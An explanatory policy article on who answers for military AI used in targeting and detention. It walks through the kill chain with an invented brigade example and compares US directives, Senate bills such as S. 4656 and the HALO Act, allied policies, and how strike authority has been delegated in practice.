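# Accountable human decision-makers for high-consequence military AI

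## Where AI enters decisions to strike or detain

An accountable decision-maker for military AI is the identified person, or chain of people, who has authority over a use of AI and answers for its results. Armed forces now use AI to recommend targets, guide weapons and pick out people for detention, and most say that a human remains responsible for what follows. Whether that is true depends on factors such as who the person is, what orders they have, how much evidence and time they get, and whether they can stop the system. The question matters most for high-consequence applications, those whose failure or misuse could cause death, serious injury, unlawful force or wrongful detention.

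US officials emphasize who makes the final decision. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, in testimony that CNN reported and KTVZ carried. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Both could be right, because a person may make every final decision and still lack the information, time or ability to challenge what the software recommends, which was Mysyshyn's complaint.

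### How widely militaries use AI in targeting

Most of the public evidence is American. The main system, Maven, is made by the company Palantir and combines intelligence and sensor data on a digital map. By March 2026 all US combatant commands (the large headquarters that run operations) were using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and a Pentagon memo promised it stable long-term funding. That month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated its use in targeting in a video, according to a CNN story on ABC 17 News.

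The war with Iran showed how fast a force with such tools can work. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Spread evenly, that first day comes to one target every 86 seconds across the whole force. The figure does not show how many of the targets were first proposed by software, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the rate only "seemingly" a product of AI adoption. It also identifies a risk that technology will drive human decisions when people and machines work at such different speeds.

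Newer tools do more of the work. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a defence official described how generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, might rank targets and recommend which to strike first, with humans checking the result. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

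Doctrine is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a June Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The revision envisages systems in which AI starts some of the steps while a human supervises. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and nothing in the reported changes contradicts that. But the human's job does change. This matters little when software starts a search for a vehicle, but it matters more when software starts the request to strike the vehicle, because the officer is then responding to a proposal that the software has framed.

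### One strike, step by step

In an invented example, a brigade's small targeting cell receives 240 AI target recommendations a day. One approving officer is on duty for each of two 12-hour watches. The cell uses a loitering munition, a small armed drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. It flies at 30 metres a second.

US forces commonly divide a strike on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Strikes on targets known well in advance, such as a bridge, are slower and more deliberate but involve many of the same judgments. Suppose the invented cell is looking for a rocket launcher in woodland near a village.

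The brigade's intelligence staff decide where drones and other sensors should look for the launcher. Software then sorts through the imagery and radio signals and flags an object that resembles it. AI has been used longest for this kind of work. Nobody needs authority to use force at this stage.

Analysts fix the target by establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. They compare the software's label with other evidence, such as a second sensor, an intercepted message, or a picture from the day before. A mistake here can easily carry forward, because everyone later in the chain sees a file already labeled "launcher". Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, described a 230-page Pentagon manual on this work, in which the military warned that careless target development could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

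Tracking means keeping the object in view. Operations staff assign the drones, and software links one sighting to the next, though it can link them wrongly. If the launcher and a farm lorry pass under the same trees, the software may then track the lorry as if it were the launcher.

The decision to use force is made in the step called "target". Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check the rules of engagement, the orders that say when, where and against whom force may be used. AI can rank the target against others and suggest a weapon for it. A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether the proposed strike complies with the law and the rules of engagement, but normally does not approve it. The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated that power, decides whether to approve it. In the invented cell, that officer has 120 recommendations to review in a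 watch. That allows six minutes for each, assuming no time goes to meals or radio calls and no case takes longer than the rest.

To attack, an operator launches the munition or sends it out of its holding pattern. At 30 metres a second, the munition takes five minutes to reach a launcher nine kilometres away, long enough for a family to walk into the clearing. The operator or the approving officer can still call off the attack if someone is watching and the radio link holds.

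Finally, intelligence staff assess the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but if the same model that misclassified a lorry as a launcher also analyses the wreckage, it may well repeat the error.

So the officer's approval comes late, after other people and software have settled where to look, what the object is, how urgent it is and which weapon suits it. This differs from the popular picture of a machine choosing whom to kill and a human signing off. The RUSI analysts stress that no single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) goes further and treats the idea that humans have left the loop as a misunderstanding. Still, speed has a drawback even where every human keeps their role. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic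 Speed and the Future of Lethality*, counts delay, limited attention and bureaucratic friction among the things that have restrained the use of force. Some of that friction was waste, but some of it gave an analyst time to notice the lorry.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

People often use "autonomous weapon" for everything described above. The differences matter, because they determine which human choice remains.

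A decision-support system, such as Maven, analyses, ranks or recommends but does not itself apply force. Such systems have uses well beyond targeting. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explores using them for ammunition resupply and planning air operations.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, as an example. Operators largely piloted its earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, though the guidance system could still pursue a selected target after the radio link failed. The invented brigade's munition is also semi-autonomous, since it attacks only what the officer has approved.

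An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and attacks radar emitters it detects on its own, arguably meets that definition. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has called an autonomous loitering munition, is a more recent candidate.

In an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as weapons of this kind, able to carry out the whole mission while an operator watches. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage each target, and an Altius used that way is semi-autonomous. The same drone can therefore change category when a commander changes the procedure, so the label on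 a data sheet is poor evidence of who decides to strike.

The boundaries are also uncertain in the field. In its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not all tanks of a given model. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets.

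The Department of Defense directive covers only weapon systems, so decision-support software that only recommends targets falls outside it, no matter how much its recommendations influence the strike.

### What the law asks a person to judge

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to every attack, with or without AI. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce the harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

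Software can help with parts of this. A clear image of a launcher is useful evidence for distinction, and a good map of occupied buildings helps with precautions. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software. Suppose the model in the invented cell reports 92 per cent confidence that the object is a launcher. The officer cannot tell from that number who is asleep in the house next door, or how much danger to those people destroying one launcher would justify. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may treat a probability as a legal assessment, weakening the protection of civilians. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this mistake easier to make.

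The law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences. According to CNN, it places no other explicit limit on where in the kill chain forces may use AI. A commander can therefore lawfully let software do much of the work if the attack meets the three rules, but remains responsible for the result.

Detention raises the same question of who decides. Forces may hold captured enemy fighters as prisoners of war, and may intern civilians only for serious reasons of security. In both cases, someone has to judge who the person is and, for a civilian, what threat they pose. Software can shape that judgment much as it shapes a strike, by matching a face or a phone to a name and attaching a score, so the same file can be used to detain someone or to target them. The U.S. Senate bill *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* reflects this overlap in a definition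 that groups watchlists, scores and targeting packages in a single class of records about individuals. A person wrongly detained survives the initial mistake, but can be held for months because a patrol acted on a bad score, and that score may be the only recorded reason for the detention.

### Five things a decision-maker needs

The same bill, S. 4656, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 and which is not law, contains a useful list. Its section 4 would bar the Pentagon from substituting AI for accountable human judgment in decisions on force, detention and other high-consequence applications. Each application would need an identified decision-maker or chain of decision-makers, with authority to match the risk. "As appropriate to the application", those people would have five things:

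1. Documented commander's intent and mission parameters. Commander's intent is a statement of the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Mission parameters are the written limits on targets, area, time, acceptable harm and permitted system functions.
2. Sufficient training on what the application can do, what it cannot do, and its failure modes, meaning the specific, recognisable ways in which it goes wrong. Mistaking snow-covered lorries for launchers would be one.
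3. Access to the information needed to understand the basis for significant outputs or recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". For the invented cell this might mean the images behind a recommendation and the time at which a drone took them. The qualifier could excuse a good deal, since some models give no reliable account of how they reached an answer.
4. Authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate or terminate use of the application. A pause is a temporary halt until stated conditions for resuming are met, while an override replaces or cancels one particular output or action. The words "practical ability" matter here, because an officer may have every right to cancel a strike and no working radio link to the munition.
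5. Procedures for escalation, which in this context means passing a doubt, an odd output or an incident to a higher or independent reviewer, and has nothing to do with widening a conflict. For the officer with six minutes and a blurred picture of something under the trees, it would provide an answer besides yes and no.

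## What current rules and proposed laws require

No treaty or US statute yet requires all five of the measures in S. 4656. The law of armed conflict binds every commander, but its main treaties predate targeting software and contain no detail on how a person should supervise a machine. That detail comes mostly from internal policies, which a defence ministry can rewrite or waive, and from voluntary commitments, which no court enforces. Congress could turn some of it into law through the 2027 defence authorization bill, but that bill was still unfinished on 8 December 2026.

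### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It dates from 2012, and its last public revision took effect in January 2023. It requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, although people sometimes say it does.

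Several duties make that phrase somewhat more specific. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to use it lawfully and with judgment. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

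Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review.

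The exemptions from senior review are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it, so the invented brigade's loitering munition would not either, although it would still need testing and a legal review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt, provided they engage only objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

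### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, an order on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

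The deadline for the update was 3 September. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July, and the lack of any announcement by early December suggests that the 2023 text is still the latest public version. An unpublished revision is possible, and the classified annex that the memorandum also called for could contain related rules.

The delay matters because the order's stated policy is to accelerate adoption and remove unnecessary barriers, though it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The memorandum does not require any of these changes, but the Pentagon could easily make them because it can amend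 its own directive without a vote in Congress.

The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It has no separate rule on who is accountable for a strike. It also bars companies from being able to disable military AI without the government's approval, which would limit one outside check on how forces use it.

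Companies had already been losing influence over those uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a new Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, after the company refused to remove contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Contracts are a weak way to maintain a public rule because the parties can renegotiate them or the government can buy from another supplier.

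### The bills in Congress

S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, would move much of this into statute. Under section 3, the defence secretary would designate certain uses of AI as high-consequence and would have to include several that the bill names. One is AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that only recommends targets, so the hypothetical brigade's software would qualify.

Before forces could use such an application in operations, an official no lower in rank than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. The official would have to confirm, "as appropriate to the application", that the department had tested it realistically, reviewed its legality, and documented its intended missions and failure modes. Other requirements cover shutdown procedures, fallback plans, logs, training and monitoring after deployment.

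The secretary would also have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment. The notice would describe the application, its mission, its testing and its safeguards, and identify the accountable decision-makers and operators. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. A campaign that moved as fast as the first day of the war with Iran could then be well under way before Congress heard about a new targeting tool.

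The duty to notify is also limited because it applies only to the first deployment of a "category" of application. If the Pentagon defined a category as broadly as "target recommendation", a later and very different product might need no new notice. The approval rule is stronger because it covers each application.

S. 4656 would restrict the weapons themselves much more than the directive does. It would ban autonomous weapons apart from a few exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles. Under the directive, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt from senior review, but the bill has no matching exception. To field any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the system and its mission, and the permission would lapse after three years. As drafted, even semi-autonomous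 weapons, including ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, would need the secretary's certification, which could require considerable paperwork.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a second U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* (S. 4697), on 8 June. It would regulate autonomous weapons more than ban them. Each covered weapon would be limited to a set time, area and group of targets, and a "designated commander" would answer for each engagement or class of engagements. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could not choose new targets on its own. Operators and commanders would review their training every quarter, and the system would record target data, its decision logic and the operators' actions.

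Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Stand-alone defence bills seldom pass, so these two bills' ideas have a better chance as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. On 16 June the committee reported its version, which includes the AI and autonomous weapons rules that the Arms Control Association covered. The House passed its version on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to put robust limits in the bill.

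On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. Both chambers still had to pass the same text and send it to the president.

It is unclear whether the Senate panel's AI weapons rules survived, because the committee did not mention them when it announced the text. The procurement and research section headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. None refers to human judgment over force, but the bill has nine divisions, and a rule on it could appear elsewhere.

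### Allied policies and international commitments

The British defence ministry's rulebook for dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), is broader than the Pentagon's weapons directive and covers AI across defence, from weapons to back-office software. It builds on five ethical principles, one of which requires clear human responsibility for a system throughout its life. Senior officers in each part of the ministry oversee compliance, and the more serious ethical risks go to more senior people. Australia adopted its own defence AI policy in March 2026. Such policies bind officials and service members through their employer's orders, so a breach can end someone's career even if it breaks no law.

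NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They include clear human responsibility, outputs that people can understand and trace, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is more specific. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it undertake, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications and to train personnel well enough to reduce automation bias. Neither text creates a legal duty or a body to check whether states comply.

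Support for such texts may be weakening. In February 2026, Spain hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, which produced a text called *Pathways to Action*. Published counts of the states that endorsed it differ. Reuters reported at the close that 35 of the 85 countries attending had done so, and that the United States and China had not. States can sign up after a summit ends, so 35 is best read as the count on the day. About 60 had backed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024.

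The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held under a UN convention on conventional weapons and require consensus, so a single government can block a result. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The decision places no new duty on commanders for now. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

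The table compares the instruments detailed enough to measure against the five elements, starting with the existing law of armed conflict.

| Instrument | Status | Intent and limits | Training | Access to evidence | Power to stop | Raising doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | Lawful targets only; no excessive civilian harm | States must teach the law | Verify targets as far as feasible | Call off unlawful attacks | Legal advisers for commanders |
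| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | Time and area that match the commander's intentions | Certified operators | Auditable technology; clear system status | Ways to deactivate functions | No set route for operators |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Internal policy | None specific | Curriculum on AI's abilities and limits | None specific | Systems must be controllable | Defines incident response but assigns no duty |
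| U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 | Bill | Documented intent and mission parameters | Abilities, limits and failure modes | Basis for significant outputs, where feasible | Authority and practical ability | Procedures for further human review |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 4697 (HALO Act) | Bill | Set time, area and targets | Quarterly review | Explainable as far as possible; feedback on data quality | Ways to disable every function | Commander's review before force goes beyond the limits |
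| UK JSP 936 | Internal policy | Clear responsibility and intended use | Competent users | Relevant people must understand outputs | Defined means of human control | Serious ethical risks go to senior officials |
| NATO principles | Voluntary commitment | Lawful use for intended functions | None specific | Understandable, traceable outputs | Ability to disengage or deactivate | None specific |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary commitment | Explicit, well-defined uses | Abilities, limits and automation bias | Auditable methods and data | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Senior oversight, but no set route for operators |

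Almost all the rules and proposed laws cover switching a system off, but far fewer cover what a junior analyst should do about a doubtful output. This may be because engineers can build and test an off switch, while a process for raising doubts depends on senior officers being willing to listen.

### Human judgment or human control

Many of these texts reflect a long argument over two phrases. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many other states and groups such as Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want "meaningful human control". The phrases put the human decision in different places, though they can sound interchangeable.

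The US phrase concerns the decision to use force, which a commander can make well before the weapon finds a target. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a US government paper for the Geneva talks, argues that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles may have only seconds to respond, so its captain exercises judgment mainly by deciding when to turn on the automatic defences. The paper also warns that focusing on control could mislead, because an operator can steer a weapon by hand and still understand little about the target, while an automated guidance system may carry out a commander's intention more accurately.

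The British group Article 36 began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013, and its paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) sets out the requirements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the target area and how the weapon will behave there. A person must be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result. Supporters argue that the law already requires a person to judge each attack in its own circumstances, and that nobody can do this if they learn what the target was only after the attack.

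The difference is clearest with a weapon that searches a wide area for enemy radars for six hours. A US commander could argue that they exercised judgment in choosing the area, the hours, the type of target and the acceptable risk. A supporter of meaningful control would ask how much the commander could foresee, and whether anyone decided to attack a radar that stood beside a hospital in the fifth hour. They disagree largely about whether deciding to release a weapon into an area also counts as deciding about each target it finds there.

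In the invented brigade cell, an officer approves each target, so both phrases seem to fit. If the munition has passed its tests, the officer has had the right training and the limits are clear, the Pentagon would have a good case that this is an appropriate level of judgment. Under Article 36's version, someone would also have to consider whether six minutes and one blurred image were enough for this particular strike. A radio link that fails during the munition's five-minute flight would count heavily against it. The two standards are closer than the phrases suggest, however, because the directive also requires controls that let operators make informed decisions, and a demanding commander could read "appropriate" quite strictly.

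The word "appropriate" lets the armed forces decide whether their own supervision was good enough, and they may decide differently when a war is going badly. "Meaningful" has no agreed legal definition. Horowitz and Scharre warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) against holding new weapons to an idealised standard that older ones never met. For example, Second World War bomber crews chose when to release their bombs but had no control over them after that.

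Governments have begun to combine the phrases. Drafts in the Geneva talks have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Britain speaks of "context-appropriate human involvement". The American bills follow the same trend. S. 4656 keeps the Pentagon's wording as a condition for the weapons it would allow, but would require "accountable human judgment" in decisions on force and detention. The HALO Act would go further and require the designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". It does not define "control", so if it passed, the Pentagon's lawyers and perhaps the courts would have to interpret the word.

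### The gap for decision-support software

Both the dispute over the two phrases and the most detailed rules are mostly about weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, or software that only recommends targets. In the invented brigade, it applies to the munition but not to the targeting software.

The directive's 2023 text requires developers to test the AI in a weapon, check its resistance to enemy interference and confirm that they can quickly reprogram it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too broad in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

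The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply to all its AI, including decision-support software. They call for appropriate judgment, traceable methods and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. But they are general, and the Pentagon's system for implementing them is weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that system in a report published in October 2026. Officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always adhere closely to the guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included target-recognition tools. As of February, the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.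 With so few people, it would struggle to check many projects closely.

Until June 2026 the United States also had a more specific rule. A framework issued under President Biden in 2024 barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum behind that framework, along with its associated guidance. Officials had 90 days to write a replacement policy for AI in national security systems. That policy could matter as much to the brigade's targeting software as a new Directive 3000.09 would to the munition.

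International law has a similar gap. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method". A state that reads that phrase narrowly can deploy such software without the review.

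JSP 936, the NATO principles and the Political Declaration all cover decision support as well as weapons, but none has the force of statute. The HALO Act would if it passed, but it applies only to weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires a weapon both to select and to engage them. Because of the "or", a lawyer could argue that the Act covers some targeting software, but would first have to show that the software was part of a weapon system.

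Of the US proposals, S. 4656 addresses the gap most directly, because it names target recommendation as a high-consequence use. CSIS instead suggests changing the definitions so that the whole kill chain counts as a weapon system. That would make it much harder to exempt software just because a separate machine carries the warhead. It could also cause delays, because if the directive's rule on substantial changes applied to a whole network of sensors and models, one major software update might send the network back for senior review.

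## Naming the person or chain responsible

Somebody has to decide who is responsible for the brigade's targeting software before anyone can answer for it. Several people make choices that contribute to a strike, sometimes years apart, and most of them never meet. The signature on a strike approval covers only the last few minutes of that process. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, treats each choice that leads to a strike as a point where accountability can apply or fail.

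### Four decisions and who answers for them

Someone approves a system for use, someone sets limits for the operation, someone approves each strike, and someone operates the equipment. In the invented brigade, responsibility might divide like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they answer for | What they cannot fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the system for use | A senior official, advised by testers and lawyers | Realistic testing; honest warnings about failure modes; suitable missions | One officer's misreading of one image |
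| Setting limits for the operation | Theatre and brigade commanders | Permitted targets, area and civilian harm; enough staff to review recommendations | A hidden software fault that testers should have found |
| Approving a strike | The watch officer | Judging this target on the evidence available; refusing when the evidence is too thin | The number of recommendations; evidence that nobody passed on |
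| Operating the system | The munition's operator | Attacking only the approved target; watching for changes; calling off the attack | An earlier misidentification that the operator could not see |

These divisions matter most when the cause of an error arose long before the software was used. Suppose the software mistakes snow-covered lorries for launchers because nobody tested it in snow. The official who approved it for winter operations is then more responsible than the watch officer, who saw a plausible picture and a high score. But if the testers had found and recorded the fault, and the brigade commander used the software in snow anyway, the commander would bear most of the responsibility.

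Limits on an operation usually come from several headquarters. US theatre commanders issue their own orders, but these derive from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signs. According to Just Security, the latest version dates from 2005, long before software could propose hundreds of targets a day. Commanders at lower levels therefore have to decide much for themselves, including how many officers will review the software's output. This seemingly routine staffing decision determines how much thought each strike gets.

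The table leaves out the people who maintain the data. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a missile attack in Iran that killed 175 people at a school, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led Maven to target the school, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. He blamed the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If that account is right, an approving officer could have checked the file carefully and found nothing wrong. Someone therefore needs to be accountable for keeping target records current, even though that person never approves a strike.

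### A senior name or a near one

S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, allows for one accountable decision-maker or a chain of them, but it has no scale for judging whether their authority is "commensurate to the operational risk". The Pentagon could reasonably let a watch officer approve an attack on a launcher in empty woodland but require a general's approval if the same launcher were beside a clinic. It could also name a chain of six people without recording who is responsible for what, and after a bad strike each of them could blame the next.

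The HALO Act, the other U.S. Senate bill, defines its designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain with either operational or administrative command of the weapon. That officer would be accountable regardless of how much AI had contributed to choosing the target. The bill also requires the chain of command to match the one for operations without such weapons, so a force could not create a separate, vaguer line of responsibility for AI.

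But "highest ranking" could refer to an officer far up the chain of command. A brigade commander answers to a division commander, who also has a superior, and "administrative" may include officers who supply and organise a force without directing its battles. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" over drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. Depending on the powers it receives, a lawyer might argue that the officer leading it is the designated commander for weapons that officer has never seen used. The definition also excludes the president and the defence secretary, because they are civilians, even for a strike they personally ordered.

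There is a good case for naming someone senior. A general, unlike a watch officer, can add staff, demand better tests or withdraw a tool from every unit at once. Senior people also see the total harm across many strikes and are harder to scapegoat.

The main reasons to name someone close to the strike are knowledge and time. The watch officer sees the image, can ask the analyst about it, and can still call off the munition. A general with four brigades like the hypothetical one would receive 960 recommendations a day, or one every 90 seconds. Nobody can judge individual targets at that rate. The HALO Act's reference to a "class of engagements" would let the general decide on types of strike instead, but someone else would then have to judge whether the object under the trees is a launcher.

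Each use therefore needs at least two named people, a senior person who answers for the conditions under which others decide and someone closer to the use who answers for the decision itself. S. 4656 fits this arrangement better because it allows a chain of responsible people, though the Pentagon would have to record what each person is responsible for.

### How armed forces delegate strikes

The power to approve strikes moves up and down the chain of command with politics and the pace of fighting. L'Orient Today's *Trump quietly rolls back restrictions on US airstrikes* cites reporting by the Intercept that US strikes in Yemen and Somalia under President Obama required approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and two independent forms of intelligence confirming the target's identity.

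In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed limits set under President Biden, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. High-ranking officers could now decide when to strike, without White House approval, if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Civilian leaders kept a say over who could be a target. A defence official told Air Force Times that military leaders thought central approval had been too slow for targets that soon move on (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025).

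Speed is a fair reason to delegate some decisions. Wes Bryant, an Air Force special operations veteran, told The Spokesman-Review that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints", which he said made sense for operations with major geopolitical implications but not for all operations. Delegation is easier to justify for defence against drones, because a drone may arrive within minutes. So *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend the airspace over US bases.

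Israel's orders at the start of the Gaza war went much further. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Ynetnews, drew on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources. It found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, a senior command authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that each risked up to 20 civilian lives. In earlier operations, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to as many as five civilians, and rarely to ten or more.

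A senior Israeli officer told the newspaper that the army believed the country faced an existential threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which meant delegating authority that senior commanders normally kept. The army confirmed that its rules had changed but said its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the law". It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnel network and its use of civilians as human shields. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reported the same defence.

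The order changed both who could approve a strike and how much civilian harm that person could accept. An identifiable officer still approved each attack, but the senior command set the limit of 20 and has to answer for it. Proportionality depends on the value of each target, so staying under a limit does not by itself make an officer's judgment lawful.

A second order, on 8 October, reportedly allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day across all strikes, and the army removed that limit two days later. Israeli military sources described the limit as a precaution that held down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. Only a headquarters could keep the running total, because an officer approving one strike could not know what dozens of others were approving at the same time.

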